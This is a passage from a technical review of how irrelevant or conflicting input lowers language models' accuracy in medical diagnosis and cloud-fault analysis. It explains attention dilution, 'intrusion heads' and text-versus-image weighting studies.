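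In written cases, typos lowered scores by 7.0 points, capital letters by 8.0 and extra white space by 8.7. These drops are oddly similar for such different changes. Either the models were equally sensitive to all three changes, or something common to the altered runs, such as how the team processed them, contributed to the loss.

Many of these changes also don't meet the strict definition of distraction, because a typo alters the evidence instead of adding to it. Extra white space and exclamation marks come closer to meeting that definition. Dramatic language is harder to judge, because a patient's tone can indicate how bad the symptoms are and because a small model, Llama-3-8B, did the rewriting.

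### Older models and the full set of test results

Hospital records contain much more than a few stray sentences, and most of what they contain has some medical relevance. The best-known study of how models handle this material is *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023. It drew on the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon). Data rules barred the team from sending the records to outside companies, so it ran Llama 2 and models derived from it on its own machines.

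In one experiment, the models received the history of the illness, the physical examination, the relevant lab results and the radiologists' reports on the abdomen together. They often diagnosed more accurately with the history and only one kind of examination. With the history and radiology reports alone, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 percentage points higher. With the history and lab results alone, its accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher, and two other models improved by 9.5 and 8.6 points.

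These gains are weaker evidence of distraction than they seem, because they apply to one disease at a time. If seeing only lab results led a model to diagnose pancreatitis in nearly everyone, its accuracy would rise for patients with pancreatitis and fall for everyone else. The most helpful examination also differed between diseases, so a doctor would have to guess the diagnosis before choosing what to show the model, as Hager and colleagues point out.

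The limit on input length may also have contributed. The models could take in only 4,096 tokens, and while the average case had 2,080, the longest had 15,023. When a case was too long, the model first summarised its radiology reports, and if it was still too long, the software cut words from the summary. The "full information" condition therefore did not include all the evidence for the longest cases.

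The order of the information also affected accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 points across all possible orders of the physical examination, lab results and radiology reports. For the other two models, the largest ranges on any disease were 7.9 and 5.4 points. No single order worked best for all four diseases.

Removing the normal lab results generally improved accuracy. This reduced the clutter, but it also left only abnormal results in the prompt, so the models no longer had to judge which results were normal, which they did badly. Even with the normal range printed beside each value, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 50.1% of the high results, and WizardLM, another Llama 2 model, only 24.1%. The filter could harm a model that interprets lab results better, because a normal result can rule out a disease.

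Even these models did not generally benefit from having less information. When they had to request each examination themselves, their average accuracy fell from 59–68% to 46–55%, and they often failed to ask for tests that medical guidelines require.

### Newer models and fuller records

In November 2026, some of the same researchers returned to the Boston hospital's records with newer models and a harder test. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,000 patients and 19 possible diseases, and the model must request each examination, lab test or scan by name. The larger models scored 82–88%, and a very small one, Qwen3.5 2B, scored 51.3%. Most models did better on the older test of four diseases, where they receive all the information at once.

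Those scores are far above the Llama 2 models' scores, so a full set of results no longer prevents a model from diagnosing these patients. But Schwethelm and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with one examination at a time, so today's models might also do better with less information, although their higher scores leave less room to improve.

The records are also tidier than the information a doctor faces during diagnosis. Much of their content came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Schwethelm and colleagues note that these summaries may omit distracting observations and rejected hypotheses. A model that reads them benefits from doctors' earlier decisions about what matters.

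More data clearly helped Llama-3.3-70B in *MedClarify* (February 2026), which tested the model on written cases with one kind of information missing. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 points without lab results and by 16.6 without imaging results. Hiding the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 points each. Removing traces had the opposite effect in Riddell and colleagues' study of cloud faults. People who write teaching cases choose results that lead to the diagnosis, whereas nobody had selected the trace alerts for their value in finding the cause.

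Long patient histories are less selective, and models do worse on the longer ones. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, accuracy fell steadily across four groups of increasingly long records. The models' explanations also mentioned less of the evidence for the right decision, as graded by another model. However, patients with longer records probably have more complicated illnesses, so length may not be the only cause.

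*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested an easier task than diagnosis, finding single facts in patients' records. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records to 93.8% on the longest quarter. The accuracy of a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. Llama-Poro-2-70B had the largest drop, from 92.6% to 6.2%, because the longest records exceeded its input limit. As with the Boston patients, the groups of records differed in more than length.

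Where a detail appears in a long medical history can also matter. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) cites the MedOdyssey benchmark as evidence that models also lose track of medical information in the middle of a long text. If a patient has decades of records, the finding that decides the diagnosis could be anywhere in them, including the middle.

### The dilution effect in people

Irrelevant details affect people's judgment too. In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions from useful facts about a person when useless facts are mixed in. They proposed that people judge by resemblance. Someone with several traits typical of a group seems likely to belong to it, but a few neutral details weaken the resemblance, even though they aren't evidence either way.

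An ideal reasoner would ignore a useless fact, so dilution is an error, but it doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who is 80% sure of appendicitis might drop to 65% after hearing about the patient's hobbies, and would still diagnose appendicitis. The error changes the decision only when the two leading diagnoses are about equally likely, or when the doctor has to be fairly sure before acting.

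The examples from MedDistractQA and the Amazon study look different from dilution in people. GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer that the joke suggested instead of becoming less sure about the boy's virus, and Llama 3.1 8B based a whole diagnosis on the mention of a kitchen countertop. One suggested cause of dilution in people may still apply to models. Psychologists later argued that people assume a speaker mentions a detail because it matters, and GPT-4o seems to have made a similar assumption about the exam question.

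### Clinicians and models on the same cases

Vishwanath and colleagues write that human clinicians can filter out irrelevant information, but they tested only models. The MIT team compared models with clinicians in later work. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of that work, told MIT News that the models were fragile to changes that did not affect human clinicians.

A 2026 preprint by Nadkarni and Omar, *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, reports a more detailed comparison. Each case came in two versions, identical except for one added detail that suggested a less likely disease. In one example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle aches for five days, and the intended diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection. The added detail, that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, suggests malaria. Both versions offered the same four answers, so malaria was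 an option even without the trip.

The 47 human participants were mostly doctors, with some medical students. They answered 24 questions each, drawn from 21 of the study's 100 cases. The table compares their answers with the models' on those 21 cases. The three frontier models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest available in June 2026.

| Group | Correct without the detail | Correct with the detail | Chose the suggested disease with the detail |
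|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 86.3% | 54.6% | 27.8% |
| Main panel of 20 models | 89.7% | 8.4% | 88.7% |
| Three frontier models | 99.1% | 39.0% | 59.4% |

The added detail misled people too, but it had a much larger effect on the models. All 22 models in the study (Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both groups) chose the suggested disease more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate among the models, at 53.6%. Leaving out the medical students widened the gap slightly.

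This counts as distraction only if the intended answers were right. A recent trip to a country with malaria, for example, is a good reason to suspect malaria in someone with a fever. The study team's physicians reviewed the cases and revised or removed any in which the detail made the suggested disease the most likely one. The preprint cites the clinicians' 86.3% agreement with the intended answers as outside support, but that figure comes from the versions without the detail. With the detail, only 54.6% of the clinicians' responses matched the intended answer.

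The other 79 cases, which the clinicians did not see, seem to have been less clear-cut. Without any added detail, the frontier models chose the intended answer only 65.2% of the time across all 100 cases, which implies about 56% on those 79. The safest conclusion is that the models gave the added details far more weight than clinicians did, though it is less certain how much weight the details deserved.

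Neither the models nor the clinicians had ideal conditions for careful reasoning. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning so that they could treat all 22 alike, and half of the clinicians' correct answers took about nine seconds or less. With more time, either group might have considered diseases other than the first one that seemed to fit.

A different prompt reduced the effect. It instructed the models to give priority to how common each disease is, and not to let a striking detail settle the diagnosis unless it made a real difference to the odds. Its examples of details to treat with caution were travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation. With this prompt, the frontier models' accuracy on cases with the added detail rose from 44.7% to 68.5% across all 100 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well with the detail (75.0%) as without it (74.8%). In MedDistractQA, by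 contrast, a much more general warning about irrelevant information made no significant difference.

An instruction like this could be dangerous in a clinic. In every case in the study, the disease that the detail suggested was the wrong answer, so a model could ignore all such details without losing accuracy. A fair test would also include cases where the detail points to the right diagnosis, such as a traveller whose fever is caused by malaria.

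## How extra text interferes inside the model

GPT-4o's answer changed when the patient joked about single-stranded DNA, but the answer alone can't show what happened inside the model. With open-weight models, researchers can record the numbers the model computes at each step, then alter some of them to see whether the answer changes. Their work suggests that extra text does harm in two ways. It can draw the model's attention away from the evidence, and it can add irrelevant information at the place where the model forms its answer.

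### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Much of the computation in a layer processes one token at a time. Each layer also has many attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Suppose a prompt lists some alerts and ends with "The faulty component is". At the last position, a head computes a query vector, which it compares with a key vector from every token so far. The comparison gives each token i a score sᵢ, which is high if the token has the kind of content the head has learned to pick out. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

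wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Each token also has a value vector, which holds the information to pass on. The head takes a weighted sum of the value vectors, and the result goes into the vector at the last position. After the final layer, the model uses that vector to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

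The attention weights are all above zero and add up to 1, so every extra token, even an irrelevant one, takes some weight from the others.

### One relevant token among thousands

Imagine that one token is relevant and scores 5 higher than each of n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n).

Since e⁵ is about 148, the relevant token's weight is about 0.60 with 100 distractors, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. This is called dilution. Each distractor gets far less weight than the relevant token, but 10,000 of them together get 98.5% of the total.

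Keeping the weight at 0.60 with 10,000 distractors would require a gap of 9.6 instead of 5. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the input's length to guarantee a fixed weight against the worst possible distractors.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution must eventually happen in any softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits. It happens sooner when the gap between the head's highest and lowest scores is smaller. On about 4,000 tokens of code, that gap averaged 5.7 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B. With 10,000 other tokens in the prompt, a head with that gap could give any one token at most about 3% of its weight. But the largest gap in any head was 14.8, and a head with that gap could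 still give one token over 99%.

The example leaves out much of what a real model does. A model has hundreds of attention heads, and training adjusts how sharply each one separates relevant tokens from the rest. A few sharp heads may be enough to find the evidence, and later layers can build on their output.

The example also leaves out what the distractors contribute to the head's output. If their value vectors were as long as the relevant token's but pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out. By a rough calculation, 10,000 such distractors would together contribute a vector of length about 0.01, compared with 0.015 for the relevant token. But thousands of alerts that all read "slow" would have similar value vectors, so their contributions would add up.

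### Distractors that resemble the evidence

Real distractors have different scores, and the highest-scoring ones matter most. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models the scores as random draws from a bell curve. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. As distractors are added, one will therefore eventually outscore a relevant token whose score is fixed. This effect depends on the number of distractors that could plausibly compete with the relevant token, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens.

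Alerts often come in bursts, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) models distractors in clusters whose scores rise and fall together. If one alert in a cluster scores high, the others probably do too, and their weights add up.

Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the 1–2% of attention heads that best pick out the passage with the answer. That passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than harmless filler, but only 2 to 3 higher than on-topic passages. On average, an on-topic token received as much attention weight as about 340 tokens of harmless filler. At that ratio, replacing a tenth of the filler with on-topic passages makes the competition for attention about 35 times as strong, and replacing the rest increases it only about tenfold further. This fits the team's finding that replacing the first tenth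 caused more than half of the drop in accuracy.

### Measurements of dilution in long inputs

The clearest evidence of dilution comes from prompts of about a million tokens. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to identify which of up to 10,000 documents in its prompt answers a question. As the number of documents grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output's overall size barely changed, so the other documents' contributions did not cancel out.

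With 10,000 documents from the MS MARCO dataset, the model identified the right one only 0.2% of the time. The team then multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grew with the number of documents, and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. These changes raised accuracy to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model. Both act directly on the attention weights, so dilution of attention probably caused much of the failure. Training also mattered, because it used only 256 documents at a time. A larger model trained on much longer inputs reached 16.0%.

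Other work also suggests that the problem lies in softmax rather than in attention itself. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so relevant tokens can keep the same weight at any input length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), scaling the queries with the logarithm of the input length largely restored retrieval at 32,000 tokens. A fixed adjustment may not work, since accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues sharpened Llama's softmax by the same amount at every position.

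Bansal and colleagues studied a task closer to diagnosis, in which Qwen3-4B had to find the one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions, such as a duplicate payment. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, attention on the faulty entry fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. They then briefly trained the model on each log, changing only how it computes queries. For the longest logs, this raised attention to 0.25 and accuracy to 8.4%.

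That gain suggests that dilution was part of the problem, but a longer log also makes the task harder because there are more entries to check. The attention figures are averages over every head, and an average of 0.46 is surprisingly high if only 1–2% of heads do most of the retrieval, as in Llama.

### Competition and contradiction

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) measured attention and accuracy in 126,473 trials on five models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When similar sentences with other codes replaced the neutral text, the model's accuracy fell to 11–21%. In the main analysis, which covered prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, attention on the right sentence explained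 35–58% of the variation in the drop in the probability the model gave the right code, while length explained only 2–8%.

Most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Even a careful reader couldn't tell which code was right, so the problem was contradiction rather than distraction. When the other sentences were all about different things, accuracy was 97% or higher, and attention explained only 2–10% of the variation. Routine alerts from other components are more like these sentences, because they don't contradict the decisive alert. But every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether thousands of similar but consistent sentences would reduce accuracy.

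Liu also casts doubt on Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell even with the filler hidden from the model. Dilution can't explain that loss, because hidden text takes no attention weight. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral text from Qwen2.5-1.5B in the code task, the model scored 48–54%, compared with 96–99% when the text was visible. Hiding text leaves a long gap in the position numbers. Models don't encounter such gaps in training, so the gap itself may lower accuracy. Du and colleagues' tests with visible spaces don't leave this gap.

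### Five kinds of added text

Dilution explains how evidence loses weight, but not how an irrelevant word ends up in the answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces how that happens in five open-weight models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Llama-3.1-8B. All five were base models, trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants.

The team put different kinds of text in front of short prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how each kind changed the logit of the correct answer, "Berlin".

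| Kind of text | Example | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual (states a false answer) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

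If no other logit changed, a drop of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" by two-thirds. In this example, the longer irrelevant sentence did almost as much harm as a false statement about the capital.

Averaged over many prompts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it by 0.5 to 1.9 in all five.

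The correct answer remains the most likely one as long as its logit stays above those of its rivals. It can keep that lead even when its logit falls, because the rivals' logits can fall as well. In Llama, the short sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 but its lead over the strongest rival by only 0.28.

### From an irrelevant word to the answer

As the prompt passes through the layers, the model adds associated information to the vector for "Germany". This information was about as strong with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt as without one. The model also adds associations to the vectors for irrelevant words such as "Computers".

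Some heads then copied the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model forms its answer. To confirm this, the team replaced one word's information with another's while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. A head may copy a word because the prompt repeats a pattern. For example, if "Tomcat failed" appears early on, a later "Tomcat" can lead the head to copy "failed". When the team removed such cues, the copying heads kept 7–26% of their effect, compared with at most 4% for heads chosen for following such patterns. Copying without a cue may help explain why *Llama See, Llama Do* found that any word in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely to appear in the answer.

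Some attention heads, those in the middle layers that detect a stated answer, gave the irrelevant text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a correct answer in the prompt.

The team then searched for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and supported the correct answer less when that text was present. It called the 20 highest-scoring heads in each model "intrusion heads". In most of the models, the great majority of these heads were in the last third of the layers.

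To see why these heads gave less support, the team separated what they took from the added text and what they took from the rest of the prompt, mainly the question. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The support for "Berlin" weakened in the second part, so the added text weakened it indirectly.

Intrusion is probably a separate effect from dilution, even though attention to the added text must come from somewhere else. In Llama, the short sentence took about 9% of these heads' attention, but most of that came from a marker at the start of the text, where heads tend to put excess attention. The words of the question lost very little. The damage also stopped growing at about 50 tokens, even in tests with up to 300, whereas dilution would continue to grow. Intrusion therefore can't by itself explain why accuracy keeps falling over tens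 of thousands of tokens.

### Restoring the clean state

To test whether intrusion heads do harm, the team replaced their output at the last position with their output from a run without the added text. With the 100-token paragraph, this recovered 22–74% of the lost logit, while doing the same to 20 random heads recovered less than 4%. The intrusion heads therefore cause part of the loss, but in four of the five models more than two thirds of it remained after the replacement.

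The team also tried larger repairs on the four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. Two were school arithmetic problems with irrelevant quantities or sentences added, based on work by Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. The other two were HotpotQA with unrelated paragraphs added, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with unrelated abstracts added. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered.

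| Questions | Clean final state | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Arithmetic, irrelevant sentence | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| Arithmetic, irrelevant quantities | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

The first repair replaced the entire vector at the last position with the one from a clean run. This isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who could prepare the clean prompt could use it directly. It also doesn't help much to locate the damage. The team replaced the vector just two layers before the end, where the clean vector probably already contains most of the clean run's answer, so recovery would likely be close to 100% wherever the damage had occurred.

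### Masking a few heads

Masking is more practical because it needs no clean run. At the last position, the team stopped about ten heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from attending to the added context. Softmax then shifts the blocked weight to the rest of the prompt, including the question. The team chose the heads using factual prompts, left out any that were also important for finding useful evidence, and used the same heads for every task. Masking 20 heads worked less well because some of them were needed to find evidence.

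Recovery averaged 57% but varied widely. With eight unrelated paragraphs added to HotpotQA questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four added, accuracy was 44% with or without the mask. On PubMedQA, average recovery is 45.3% rather than 63.3% in an appendix that compares all three repairs under the same conditions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%.

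The runs may also have used different numbers of questions. On HotpotQA, every accuracy without a mask is an even percentage, which suggests about 50 questions, but some accuracies with a mask are odd percentages. If the number of questions did differ, part of the apparent recovery could come from using different questions.

It is also unclear why masking works. On Llama's factual prompts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. A change that small doesn't explain a 29-point gain on HotpotQA.

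The mask also has to leave useful text visible. When the team masked both an irrelevant sentence and a useful one in the same prompt, the correct answer became less likely in three of the five models. Masking only the irrelevant sentence avoids this problem, but in a real incident nobody knows in advance which alerts are irrelevant.

### Testing the mechanism on thousands of alerts

The study's circuit analysis used older base models with at most about 8 billion parameters, short factual prompts, and mostly 12 to 100 tokens of added text. Restoring the clean final state also helped models with up to 72 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, but Kukreja and colleagues did not report masking results for those models. Assistant training may also change which heads matter, since only six of the ten heads chosen in Llama-3.1-8B were among the ten chosen in its assistant version.

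Larger models may be no less likely than smaller ones to copy irrelevant words. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, but the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. An alert is neither a false statement nor a random word, so it isn't clear which trend would apply.

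Researchers could test the effect of extra alerts by starting with an open-weight model and incidents that it diagnoses correctly from a short list of alerts. They would add routine alerts from fault-free periods, increasing the number from a few to thousands. In a control, they would instead add neutral text of the same length. When the model names the faulty component, they would record its attention to the decisive alerts and the logits for the correct component and the other candidates.

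If dilution is the main problem, attention to the decisive alerts should keep falling as routine alerts accumulate, and accuracy should fall with it. If intrusion matters more, most of the harm should come from the first few routine alerts, and the model should become more likely to answer with the components they name. Replacing the names in the routine alerts with names that can't be answers would show how much of the harm comes from copying.

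To show that particular attention heads are responsible for the interference, researchers would have to choose the heads using one set of incidents and mask them on another. Masking them should restore more correct diagnoses than masking random heads in the same layers, without harming diagnosis when an alert of the same kind as the distracting one is the decisive evidence. Researchers would also have to measure what happens during the model's written reasoning, because a recent model may settle on a suspected cause thousands of tokens before its final answer, and irrelevant text can shorten that reasoning.

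## How much models rely on each kind of input

Some input types are more reliable than others. For example, if metrics identify the faulty component more often than traces do, a model should usually follow the metrics when the two disagree. A model over-relies on an input type when it gives that input more influence on its answer than the evidence justifies. To show over-reliance, a researcher has to measure both how strong the evidence was and how closely the model followed it.

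### Strength of evidence and weight

Suppose a host and the Shipping service are equally likely suspects at first. The metrics alone make the host 6 times as likely as Shipping, and the traces alone make Shipping 4 times as likely as the host. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, an ideal reasoner divides 6 by 4 and favours the host by 1.5 to 1.

A model that relies too much on traces might give them 1.5 times their proper weight on a logarithmic scale, which turns the factor of 4 into 4^1.5, or 8. The model would then favor Shipping by 8 to 6. But if the traces alone had made Shipping 10 times as likely, Shipping would have been the right answer, and relying on the traces would have been justified.

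Real telemetry signals are rarely independent of each other. A slow service often appears both in the traces and in a response-time metric, so a reasoner that multiplies a factor for each counts the same delay twice.

A hold-out experiment measures only the change in accuracy, which depends on both the weight a model gives the evidence and the strength of that evidence. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested vision-language models, which read both text and images, on questions about photographs. One of them, InternVL3, answered 49% of the questions correctly when one true document and 20 false ones accompanied the photograph, and about 73% from the photograph alone. It scored 97% with a heavily blurred photograph and one true document, and about 44% with the blurred photograph alone. Removing the text therefore raised the same model's accuracy by 24 percentage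 points in the first test and lowered it by 53 in the second.

Even when removing honest evidence raises accuracy, as removing traces did in the Waterloo study, too much weight is only one possible cause.

In a conflict test, researchers give a model two inputs that point to different answers and record which one it follows. This shows which input the model relies on more, but researchers also have to test the model with each input alone to learn whether that reliance is justified.

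### What traces add in other diagnostic systems

*MicroRCA-Agent* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to the 2025 AIOps Challenge, a competition in diagnosing cloud faults. The team ran its system with every combination of the three input types.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Logs | 23.59 |
| Traces | 31.09 |
| Metrics | 42.78 |
| Logs and traces | 35.32 |
| Traces and metrics | 48.58 |
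| Logs and metrics | 51.27 |
| All three | 50.71 |

Removing traces from the full system raised the score by only 0.56 points, about 1% of the total. This is not good evidence that traces did harm, because a language model's answers can vary between runs, and Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. Removing logs lowered the score by 2.13 points, and removing metrics lowered it by 15.39.

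Traces added 11.73 points when the model otherwise had only logs and 5.80 when it had only metrics. They added nothing when it had both, most likely because they overlap with the metrics, which already include each service's response time, error rate and number of timeouts. The paper concludes that the results confirm the value of combining all three types of input, but the table supports this only for metrics and, less strongly, for logs.

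The system also kept more of the information in the traces than the Waterloo study's "slow" labels did. Tang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of caller, callee and operation, using periods just after faults had ended as examples of normal behaviour. Each slow-call entry in the prompt gives the usual duration, the duration during the fault and the number of times the anomaly occurred, so a reader can compare the size of two delays. The prompt contains at most 20 slow-call entries and 20 failed-call entries, chosen by frequency.

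Traces helped most clearly on the telecom cases in *EviRCA*, the system that groups slow services by machine. Both systems gave the model context that a bare "slow" label lacks, which fits the idea that preparation determines whether traces help. But they differ from the Waterloo study in their models, faults and scoring too, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results comes from preparation.

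Preparing the input includes discarding normal traffic. Sun and colleagues examined 20 incidents and found useful signals in metrics, logs and traces, although most of the traces recorded normal operation.

Engineers don't give each type a fixed weight either. According to *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026), they use traces to form hypotheses, then check them against metrics and logs. In one case, this process led them to a recommendation service whose container was corrupting network packets. Traces can therefore help start a diagnosis even when they are a poor basis for the final answer. Comparing average scores with and without traces doesn't show this difference.

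The evidence a model cites is also a poor measure of what it relied on. In one of MicroRCA-Agent's failures, the model cited refused connections between Frontend and the cart service, although its prompt did not include the relevant traces. The required answer format has a step for traces, which may have encouraged the model to invent some.

### Text that contradicts a photograph

Conflicts are easier to create with text and images than with telemetry, because a researcher can write a description that contradicts a photograph. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten models and 5,500 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one description supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. A third version used an unrelated Wikipedia passage instead. Every prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

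On questions about everyday photographs, false descriptions reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%. GPT-4o's fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.9% to 68.2%. The team called the general pattern "blind faith in text", but it was far from universal even among these older models. The weaker models also did not rely on all text equally, since the unrelated passages left LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy almost unchanged at 79.4%.

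A false description may win because the model gives text too much weight, or simply because a sentence that states the answer is clearer than a picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these explanations using 2,765 conflicts. For each one, they measured the odds that a model gave to the text's answer over the image's answer when it saw both inputs, only one, or neither. They then fitted the formula

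s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀.

Here s is the log-odds with both inputs, and π₀ is the log-odds with neither. The strength of the text, e_T, is the change in the log-odds when the model sees only the text, and e_V is the equivalent for the image. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset, and both would be 1 for an ideal reasoner if the inputs were independent.

The team weakened the evidence by blurring the images and replacing words in the text at random. It fitted the weights on cases where at most one input was damaged, then predicted the models' preferences on new cases where both were. The formula explained 69–86% of the variation. A rule that followed whichever input made the model more confident did much worse, so the models were combining the evidence rather than using only one input. The weights predicted preferences almost as well when the team instead blacked out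 parts of the images and made the text less relevant.

Basavaraj and Chandel fitted nearly the same formula to four other models. The table shows the weight on text divided by the weight on the image, so a number above 1 means the model favours text. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | Barua and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96–1.27 | Barua and colleagues |
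| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | Barua and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | Barua and colleagues |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 | Basavaraj and Chandel |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 | Basavaraj and Chandel |

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* that some models favour text and others favour images.

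A model can also follow the text more often even when it gives the image more weight. For Qwen3.5-4B, on undamaged inputs from a set of real-world scenes, the text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence. The model gave the text 0.675 times the weight it gave the image, but 2.88 × 0.675 is about 1.9, so the text still had more influence. On scanned documents, where a legible image is very informative, the same calculation gives 0.95, and the model leaned towards the image.

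Other studies found that how much a model relies on an input depends on how certain the model is about it. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) reports that models follow an input type less often as its relative uncertainty grows, and warns against mistaking a limited ability to read one type for a bias against it. In the counting tasks of *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models corrected a wrong number in the prompt less often when the picture contained more objects, presumably because they were less sure of their own count.

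This method can miss a model's overreliance on an input because it measures the input's strength by how far that input alone moves the model. If any confident sentence sways a model too much, the formula counts the sentence as strong evidence and may find no bias in the weights. The same could happen with a model that treats a routine alert as proof of a fault.

A model's preference for a particular answer can also look like a preference for text. To detect this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired each conflict with its opposite. For example, one photograph might show a cat while the document describes a dog, and the other a dog while the document describes a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times has followed the text once and the image once. Between 28% and 41% of pairs had this pattern, depending on the model. Basavaraj and Chandel argue that a test in only one direction would count all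 of these cases as following the text, but that is true only if the text in that test names the favoured answer.

In the same study, the recent model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.8% when the document was true and 60.2% when it contradicted the photograph. It gave the document's false answer in 33.8% of the conflicts. That is a serious vulnerability, but it doesn't show that Gemini gives text too much weight, since InternVL3 replaced 34.8% of its correct answers with the document's false ones even though it gave images more weight than text. Basavaraj and Chandel couldn't estimate Gemini's weights because its interface doesn't provide the probabilities of its answers.

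### Chest X-rays with another patient's report

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Half were normal, and half showed one of five conditions. To create a conflict between image and text, the team replaced the text that came with each X-ray with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and counted the X-ray's label as the correct answer.

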